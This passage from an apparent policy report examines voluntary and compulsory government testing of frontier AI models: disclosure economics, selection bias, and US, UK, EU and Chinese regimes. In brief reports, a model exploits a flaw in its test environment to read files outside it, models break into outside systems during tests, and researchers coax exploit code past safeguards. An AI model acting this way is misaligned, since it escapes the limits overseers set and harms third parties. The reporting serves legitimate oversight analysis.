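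The US government reversed its position within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access without opposing the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the change, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026).

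Washington withdrew its objection to AISI testing unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Butcher describes this reversal as restoring AISI's access, but the companies still decide whether and when to share a model. If a developer finishes a model 30 days before release and the US government uses all 30 days, a British evaluator that has to wait its turn gets no time to test it. AISI can act as an independent check only if the developer lets both governments test at the same time or is willing to delay the release.

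## What can be concluded when a model is not submitted?

A missing score is usually weak evidence about a model. Economists have long argued that a seller who stays silent about quality probably has something to hide, but that argument depends on conditions that AI testing rarely meets. If they were met, buyers could learn almost as much from a missing score as from a published one. Missing models also distort published averages and rankings, which then describe only the developers that chose to enter.

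### Why silence might reveal weakness

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published versions of the argument in 1981. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the research by Dranove and Jin (2010), calls it the "unraveling result" because the best members of the silent group disclose first, then the next best, and so on.

Suppose five developers have models with a quality of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each knows its own figure, entry is free, and the test measures quality exactly. The public assumes that a silent developer is average for the silent group, so any developer above that average gains by submitting:

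| Round | Silent developers | Public's assumption | Who submits |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 1 | 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 and 70 |
| 2 | 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 3 | 30, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | Nobody |

The last developer gains nothing from its silence, since the public has worked out its quality by elimination.

Now suppose that engineers' time, legal fees and delay take the equivalent of 15 points from each developer that takes part. The developers at 90 and 70 are left with 75 and 55, both more than the 50 they would get by staying silent. The developer at 50 is left with 35, which is more than the new average of 30. But the developer at 30 would be left with 15, less than the 20 the public assumes for the two that remain, so it stays out. The developer at 10 also stays out, and the published table omits the two worst.

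The public is right that the two unsubmitted models are weak, but it cannot tell them apart. It therefore rates both at 20, which is too low for one and too high for the other.

Dranove and Jin credit the idea of a cut-off to papers from 1980 and 1982. In a large market with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, the cut-off is easy to calculate. If every developer below quality t is silent, the public assumes their average, t/2. With an entry cost of c, a developer exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way:

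t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

An entry cost of 15 keeps out all models below 30, while a cost of 5 keeps out only those below 10. Lowering the cost will therefore mostly add weaker models, which are the ones missing from the evaluator's table.

The public's expectations also affect whether developers enter. If people assumed that any silent developer was as bad as the worst, the developer at 30 would enter, because 15 is better than 10. Buyers who refuse to consider a product without a score, as some buyers of face recognition software do, put similar pressure on developers to enter.

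### Do the conditions hold for AI?

A developer's failure to submit a model reveals weakness only if results are public, the public notices which developers are missing, everyone agrees on what a good score is, and developers have no reason to stay away other than expecting a poor score.

#### Public results and visible absences

AITE publishes its results, but most government testing of unreleased models is private. In January 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked in a parliamentary question whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had received Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. He replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2026) gave the same answer in March to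 a question about xAI's Grok.

If outsiders cannot tell which models a government has tested, a developer does not harm its reputation by keeping its models out. Outsiders also cannot infer anything from a missing result if the results of submitted models are unpublished too.

Ministers have sometimes disclosed more. In June, one told the House of Lords that AISI had been among a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. But ministers choose when to confirm access, so their silence about Grok could mean either that AISI never had access to the model or that they preferred not to comment.

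Even a public leaderboard lists only the models that entered. Many readers would notice if OpenAI were missing, but few would notice if a company they had never heard of were. Amazon's refusal to submit Rekognition drew attention partly because Amazon was well known. Dranove and Jin suggest that patients may keep believing their own hospital is above average even if it publishes no scores, and loyal users of a chatbot might believe the same about a model that was not submitted.

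A rating that covers companies whether or not they enter a particular test can draw attention to those that avoid outside testing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its varied work with external testers, and gave failing overall grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Such an index grades a company's conduct, so it cannot show what score the company's model would have received on a test it did not enter.

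#### When a high score is unwelcome

Everyone agrees on which scores are good in the example of the five developers and in AITE's genome test, but not in a test for dangerous abilities. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which has no planted weaknesses. Both models broke into it when tested without cyber safeguards. A company that looks for flaws in its customers' software might want to buy such a model, while a security official might want its release delayed.

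If the five numbers measured hacking skill and the public preferred low scores, the developer at 10 would submit first and the one at 90 would not submit. When customers want a high score and officials want a low one, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer withheld a model because it was too weak to impress customers or strong enough to alarm officials.

US health plans had a similar problem. In *Incentives for voluntary disclosure of quality information in HMO markets*, Jung argues that a plan has reason to hide results that would attract people likely to need expensive care. Jung found that the pressure to disclose was important, but not strong enough to make every plan disclose.

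Companies can also have commercial reasons to withhold good results. Hotz and Xiao showed that when customers want different things, a firm may not disclose its product's quality even if the product is good and disclosure costs nothing, because better-informed customers can make firms compete harder on price. Two AI companies with nearly identical scores might both prefer that customers didn't know how similar their models were.

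All the companies in an industry can have an interest in staying silent about a harm. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were reluctant to discuss long-term harm even if their own brand was less harmful than others. Similarly, a developer whose model is less useful to criminals than its rivals' might not advertise this, because the comparison would remind customers that all the models are of some use to criminals.

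#### Innocent reasons to stay away

A model may be missing for reasons that don't depend on how good it is. AITE has very few places in its first phase, so the model may be waiting for one. A company with a closed model may be unwilling to hand over its weights. In 2026, the US government asked companies to keep new models from AISI until the government had tested them, and the government's own framework excludes open models.

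Uncertainty about the score can also stop developers from submitting good models. The developers in the example know how good their models are, but AITE's data are secret, so a company can only guess its model's score. A famous company with a strong model might decide that an unexpectedly low score would hurt it more than a high one would help.

Entering once may create an obligation to continue. Dranove and Jin cite work on sellers who score well now but fear that people will expect them to disclose again when their score is lower. A developer that entered its best model in AITE and skipped the next one would face questions that a company that had never entered would avoid.

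### What happened in other industries

Some of the best evidence comes from health insurance. *Competition and disclosure incentives*, a 2005 study by Jin, examined US health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which mostly pay only for care from doctors in their own networks. From 1991, an HMO could apply to have its standards reviewed by the National Committee for Quality Assurance, a nonprofit, which published the outcome even if it refused accreditation.

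By the end of 1998, only 36% of HMOs had applied. These plans covered 69% of HMO patients, so the average applicant had about four times as many patients as the average plan that didn't apply. The application fee was $10,000 and preparation cost another $20,000 to $90,000, which was a heavier burden for a small plan.

Cost does not seem to be the whole explanation. The committee also ran a scheme that published standard measures, such as rates of breast cancer screening, alongside patient survey results. HMOs could take part for free, although they still had to collect the data. Only about 30% of them agreed to publication each year from 1996 to 1998.

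Jin also found that HMOs with more competitors were less likely to disclose on average, although the earliest disclosures came in the most competitive areas. One explanation is that HMOs used disclosure to stand out, which works less well once several rivals have done it. The same could happen in AI, so if more developers enter the market, more of them will not necessarily take part in public tests.

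HMOs that published their scores did significantly better on both clinical measures and patient surveys than those that kept them private, Scanlon, Swaminathan and colleagues found, according to *Study questions whether competition among HMOs will inherently improve care quality*. Public Citizen, an advocacy group whose researchers worked on a 2002 study with Harvard Medical School, reported that as many as half of the participating HMOs withdrew their scores from public view from one year to the next. Poor plans were at least three times as likely to do so as the best ones.

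In Los Angeles County, some municipalities required restaurants to display their hygiene grades and others let owners choose. Jin and a co-author found that hygiene improved substantially under both systems, with little practical difference between them. Voluntary disclosure can therefore work well, at least where inspectors have already graded every restaurant and customers know to look for the grade card.

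In Maricopa County, Arizona, a missing grade was a less reliable sign of a poor restaurant inspection. Bederson, Jin and colleagues studied a voluntary scheme that began there in 2011 and found, in *Incomplete Disclosure*, that only 58% of inspections led to a grade posted online. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post them, but among those with an A, the better ones posted less often than the weaker ones. Bederson and colleagues think some of the best restaurants withheld their grades to show that they didn't need them. A leading AI company could decline a new government test for the same reason.

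These studies support a modest version of the economists' argument. Participants are often better than absentees on average, but the difference is too unreliable a basis for judging any one absentee.

### The record to the end of 2025

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, several AI companies reportedly agreed to let governments test new models before release. By May 2024, Politico had reported that AISI could not get early access to some of these models. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) said this was, "if accurate, a major concern".

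The committee asked the government to list the models AISI had tested before release and those it could not get. It also asked the government to name any developer that had refused and explain why, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The magazine asked the responsible department whether AISI had tested all the promised models, but got no response.

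The committee's wording shows that it had not confirmed the reports, and it called the companies' promise only a "reported agreement". Even if the problem affected every company at first, it no longer did by that June, when Anthropic gave AISI early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

By October 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That total includes tests before and after release, so it does not show how often companies gave early access. Anthropic gave unusually deep access. In September 2025, the company said that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information. Ticong (2026) recalls in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the researchers' findings led to changes in the company's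 defences.

#### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google and other companies promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks, and to explain whether outsiders such as government institutes had taken part in testing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. It published the card 22 days later. On 28 April, Google added details of specific safety tests and mentioned "third-party external testers", but did not name them.

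In a letter published by the campaign group PauseAI in August, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its promise. They asked it to name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model and to give the exact dates, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers".

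That reply was easy to misread as saying that AISI had tested the model before the public could use it, but Google told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI only after the March release. It would also have been wrong to infer from the model card's silence that AISI had never received the model.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a release. A Google executive had said in April that the model was "experimental" and that a safety report would follow when the model was ready for full release. But Google had already offered it to all its free users. The parliamentarians wanted companies to count a model as deployed once the public could use it. Their definition is more useful for safety testing because people can misuse a dangerous ability as soon as they have access to the model, whatever the company calls the release.

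Other companies also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, 22 days after launch. It declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". xAI released Grok 4 in July and had not published a safety report for it when the letter appeared. PauseAI's UK director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The letter is therefore not evidence that Google was worse than its competitors.

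### What public documents show about newer models

By late 2026, readers could learn more from system cards, which are longer versions of model cards. The table sets them beside other public evidence for some recent flagship models:

| Model | Evidence | Tested by a government before release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | AISI published cyber results on 1 December | Unconfirmed |
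| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | The system card has sections on AISI's tests | Yes, by the date of the card |
| Anthropic Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | The system card includes a report by METR, a nonprofit | Unconfirmed |
| Anthropic Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | News reports of withheld access | Not by AISI |
| Google Gemini 3 (2025) | A parliamentary question refers to early access for AISI | Yes |

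"Unconfirmed" means only that the evidence in the middle column is inconclusive. The table covers three developers, and the absence of xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies does not show whether governments tested their models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, reports AISI's work on alignment and on monitorability, which is how well people can detect a model's misbehaviour by watching it work. AISI must therefore have had the model before that date. It is less clear when AISI got access to the model's successor. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, two weeks before AISI published its cyber results, so AISI could have got access either before or after release.

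Anthropic released its newest flagship model on 9 November under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a METR report, which shows that an outside organisation examined the model's abilities. METR is not a government body, so its report cannot show whether AISI or CAISI also tested the model.

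A model that one government has not tested may still have undergone demanding tests elsewhere. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that AISI did not get to test before release. It still had outside testers, and Anthropic reported that one of them saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment.

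A model marked "yes" in the table may have been only partly tested. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records an argument about this in July. Charlie Maynard, an MP, said that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5, and had only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period was compressed. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models, saying it had evaluated all the recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

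In the United States, five developers have agreed to provide models to CAISI, and The Next Web reported in May that they accounted for the vast majority of frontier AI development. But the agreements do not show which models CAISI received, or when.

### How missing models distort the results

Selection bias arises when the models in a table differ systematically from the models left out. In the example with an entry cost of 15 points, the three published scores average 70, but the average for all five developers is 50. A newspaper that reported 70 as the average for all AI models would overstate it by 20 points, because the table leaves out the two developers that did not submit.

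Rankings have the same problem. The developer that scored 50 comes last in the published table, although it is better than both developers that stayed out. If it withdraws the next year out of embarrassment, the published average rises to 80 without any improvement in the models, and a government could mistake the rise for progress. The HMO study suggests that such withdrawals are a real danger, since the lowest-scoring plans were the most likely to withdraw.

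If the evaluator knows how many developers are missing, it can calculate how large the bias might be. On a scale from 0 to 100, the two missing developers could both have scored 0 or both have scored 100. The true average for all five must therefore lie between these limits:

(3 × 70 + 2 × 0) / 5 = 42
(3 × 70 + 2 × 100) / 5 = 82

An evaluator who assumes that no unsubmitted model is better than the worst submitted one can replace the 100 with 50, which lowers the upper limit to 62. The economists' argument may justify that assumption for a test of ordinary performance with public results. For a test of hacking ability, the best model might be the one that was not submitted, so the upper limit should stay at 82.

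Some conclusions hold even when models are missing. If two models take the same well-designed test, their scores can be compared without a third. The highest score also shows that at least one model can perform that well, though a better one may exist. AITE can therefore help a laboratory choose between two submitted models even if its results represent the industry poorly.

NIST could make absences more informative by listing the leading models it has not tested and the reason for each. A model might be waiting in the queue or unable to use the API, or its developer might have declined to enter. Readers could then disregard the first two reasons and ask the developers that declined to explain why. The Commons committee asked the British government for much the same thing in 2024. Some companies would dislike such a list, but without one, readers cannot distinguish a developer that avoided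 the test from one that could not take it.

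## What can a government do when a model does badly?

Under a voluntary scheme, a government can publish a bad result, report it privately to the developer, decline to buy the model or press the developer to hold the model back. It needs a separate legal power to stop a release. The US used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026. Since August, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model, fine its developer and require the developer to withdraw it.

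### What the voluntary schemes allow

AITE has no pass mark. NIST publishes the score but doesn't approve products, so it has no approval to withdraw. A company whose model did worse than guessing on the genome test could keep selling it to laboratories. CAISI tells developers what it found, and the developers decide what to change.

Executive Order 14409 gives the government no veto either. It provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (preclearance means official permission before release). But this limit applies only to that section, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used such a power against Anthropic ten days after President Trump signed the order.

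### Publication, purchasing and pressure

A low score can reduce a company's sales only if the evaluator publishes it. According to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), the administration reportedly told a testing body linked to the Commerce Department in June 2026 to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. CAISI later published reports on Chinese models, so any ban was incomplete. The companies that submitted models privately had less to fear from publication than Z.ai, which had submitted nothing.

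Governments can also make a test a condition of buying a model, as a witness proposed to Congress for face recognition. AITE has too few results for agencies to do this yet.

Political pressure is faster and harder to predict. In September, Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Two months later, ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

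The law firm Ropes & Gray warned early on that the order might be less voluntary than it looked. It wrote that voluntary frameworks with many participants tend to "harden into de facto standards of care", and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure or damage to their reputation. A standard of care is the level of caution that a court expects from a reasonable company. If criminals used a model to rob a bank and the bank sued the developer, the bank's lawyers could argue that the developer fell short of this standard because every competitor had let the government test its models first.

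Ropes & Gray compared the order to California's certification scheme for AI vendors, which applies only to the state's suppliers but could influence what other customers expect. Another firm, Alston & Bird, stressed that participation was explicitly voluntary but predicted that the framework would shape expectations about early government access. Both firms advise companies on such risks, so they have some interest in pointing them out. The first company to come under pressure soon afterwards was already cooperating, which went beyond what either firm had predicted.

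### Has testing changed a release?

#### GPT-5.6: a delay for testing

OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the government for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the launch to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

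OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 partners. OpenAI's own announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), described the arrangement more mildly, as a preview for trusted partners whose participation the company had "shared with the government", and said such a process should not become the long-term default.

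CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that everyone could use the model from 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios reported that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was entirely up to companies.

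The official was formally right, but OpenAI wrote that it had accepted the limits because they offered the strongest path to a wider release. This suggests that it expected refusing to delay that release longer.

The delay is documented, but there is no public sign that GPT-5.6 did badly. The request came before CAISI's additional tests, and the wider release came after them. In OpenAI's own tests, the model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

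#### Fable 5: a change under legal compulsion

Anthropic's Fable 5 is a clearer case of a developer changing a product, but a government test did not prompt the change. Before the launch on 9 June, the US government, AISI and other organisations spent thousands of hours trying to get around the safeguards of Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's account in Quartz (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

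Three days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one.

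Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. For the exploit, these included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

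Testing therefore had a supporting role. The pre-launch tests had not led the government to object, and CAISI's later tests helped settle a dispute that another company's research had started. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, which is a much vaguer condition than a score on a published test.

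The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used this power to restrict semiconductor exports to China. The order to Anthropic was unusually broad because it covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

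Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) argued that the administration had moved to create the licensing regime that its own order disclaimed. This goes a little too far, since a licensing regime would normally cover every developer and have criteria that an applicant could try to meet. But the immediate effect on Anthropic was much like losing a licence without knowing in advance what would lead to its loss.

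Afterwards, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its tests. These commitments are voluntary, but Anthropic made them while the government was lifting an order that had shut down the company's best products.

Feedback can also work without a threat. In 2025, government researchers' findings led Anthropic to change its defences. Such fixes may be the most common benefit of voluntary testing, but outsiders cannot count them because the reports are private.

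### The European Union can demand access

The EU's AI Act contrasts most strongly with the voluntary schemes. Its obligations for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission and must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks serious enough to affect society widely.

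Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers of increasing strength:

1. **Information:** The AI Office can require technical documents, summaries of training data and reports on a model.
2. **Evaluation:** If that information is insufficient, or the office's scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
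3. **Measures:** If the office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.

To evaluate a model, the office can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. A developer that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

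These powers do not amount to a compulsory common test, because the office does not have to evaluate every model and the Act does not give developers scores to compare with their competitors'. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves the new powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

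#### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, described the earlier supervision as very cooperative.

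The office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. It did so after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The clearest practical difference between the two approaches so far is that the AI Office can back its next request with the threat of a fine, while a voluntary evaluator that receives too little can only ask again. But legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents.

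On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission was still asking questions, including how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging the Commission to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market, which suggests that the signatories had seen none of these.

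The letter also pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Checking those declarations requires staff, and Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 when enforcement began. AISI, which has no such powers, has more than 100 technical staff. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU employ at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

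### China requires an assessment before launch

China comes closer to a pass mark. Companies that offer generative AI services to the public, and whose services could influence public opinion, must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, sets out how to do the assessment:

| Part of the assessment | Questions in the bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
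|---|---:|---:|---|
| Safety of generated content | 2,000 or more | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 or more | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 or more | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The third part prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses almost everything. The first part is fairly lenient, since a model could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass it.

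The results are much less comparable than AITE's. Each company assembles its own question bank and either runs the assessment itself or hires someone else to. Two companies can both score 95% on questions of very different difficulty. Regulators can check a model themselves during registration, but these checks do not produce a public ranking.

The assessment also has a different purpose from CAISI's tests. Companies must screen out content that includes political speech the state forbids, discrimination and violations of privacy. A high pass rate shows that a model usually follows Chinese content rules, but is little help in judging whether it could attack a computer network. According to The News, China's restrictions on its major AI companies are generally built into models before release. That makes a sudden withdrawal like Fable 5's less likely, but it also gives the state control over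 what every public chatbot can say.

### American states require disclosure and audits

The main state laws on frontier AI require companies to explain and report on their own safety work, but they do not require anyone to submit a model to a government test.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. Developers must disclose to what extent outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but the law does not require them to have a model tested externally.

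New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. It also requires companies to publish a framework, but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. A first violation can cost a company up to $1 million.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require an annual independent audit of large frontier developers, the first such requirement in a US state.

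An audit checks whether a company followed its own rules, while a model test measures what the model can do. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test for hacking ability before every release. An auditor could confirm that the company ran the test, kept the records and followed its rules about the result, without querying the model. If the test was too easy, a careful audit might still find full compliance. A government evaluator would run its own test and could get a different result.

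These laws could still support voluntary testing, because a company that has promised in its published framework to give CAISI early access would find it harder to stop quietly. The Congressional Research Service lists a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require evaluation before some AI models are deployed. The Service also suggests that Congress consider whether safety and security concerns justify such requirements more widely.

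### Would compulsory testing work better?

Once a legal power exists, a government can use it quickly, as the Commerce Department did when it gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply. The AI Act became law in 2024, and the AI Office had to wait until August 2026 to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, but most of that delay came from setting the system up. Supporters of voluntary schemes can point out that CAISI finished its extra tests of GPT-5.6 within two weeks.

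Flexibility helps evaluators keep up with models whose abilities change every few months. CAISI can add a new test without waiting for a legislature, whereas a standard with fixed question counts may suit older chatbots better than newer agents. But flexibility can also leave developers unsure of the rules. OpenAI wanted a "repeatable process" for future releases, and Anthropic called for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. Both companies have some self-interest in this, since large companies can bear the cost of regulation more easily than small ones, but both had also just seen how case-by-case decisions could disrupt a launch.

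The best argument for voluntary testing is the quality of access it gives evaluators. Developers have given CAISI models with reduced safeguards, Anthropic has shared internal security information, and OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to help with the tests. A reluctant company could obey a legal demand for access and still answer questions slowly or supply poor documentation. The EU's right to source code goes further on paper than most voluntary agreements, but without a published evaluation it is impossible to tell what evaluators would get in practice.

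However, this evidence comes from developers that chose to cooperate, and they set the limits of that cooperation. Anthropic's June promise of early access applies to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. Anthropic would usually be the first to know whether a new model met that description. A law could let the evaluator decide which models qualify.

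Critics are also right that developers can leave, as AISI found when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. But a British law requiring access would not have settled the later dispute over the White House's request that US agencies test first. The companies would have had conflicting instructions from two governments, and might have released the models later in Britain in response. Ropes & Gray saw a similar problem for foreign developers asked to submit models to the NSA, because their own governments might object to an American intelligence agency examining the models.

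There is less evidence that evaluators soften their findings to keep developers' goodwill. AISI's August report on unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models embarrassed two companies it depends on. In the US, the reported order to stop publishing came from the administration. A legal right to test models would protect CAISI from a developer that threatened to leave, but not from pressure by its own government. A duty to publish at least a summary of every result would offer more protection against that pressure.

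Compulsory entry also cannot make up for a weak test. If Congress required every developer to enter AITE, the public-safety score would still depend on one or two false alarms, and withdrawing a model because of that score would be hard to defend. The more a government can do in response to a bad result, the stronger the evidence it needs and the more a developer needs a way to challenge the result.

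An EU procedure combines the two approaches. If a developer offers commitments during a dialogue about a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. A company could still contribute its own technical solution, as Anthropic did with its classifier, but would risk a fine if it later dropped it.
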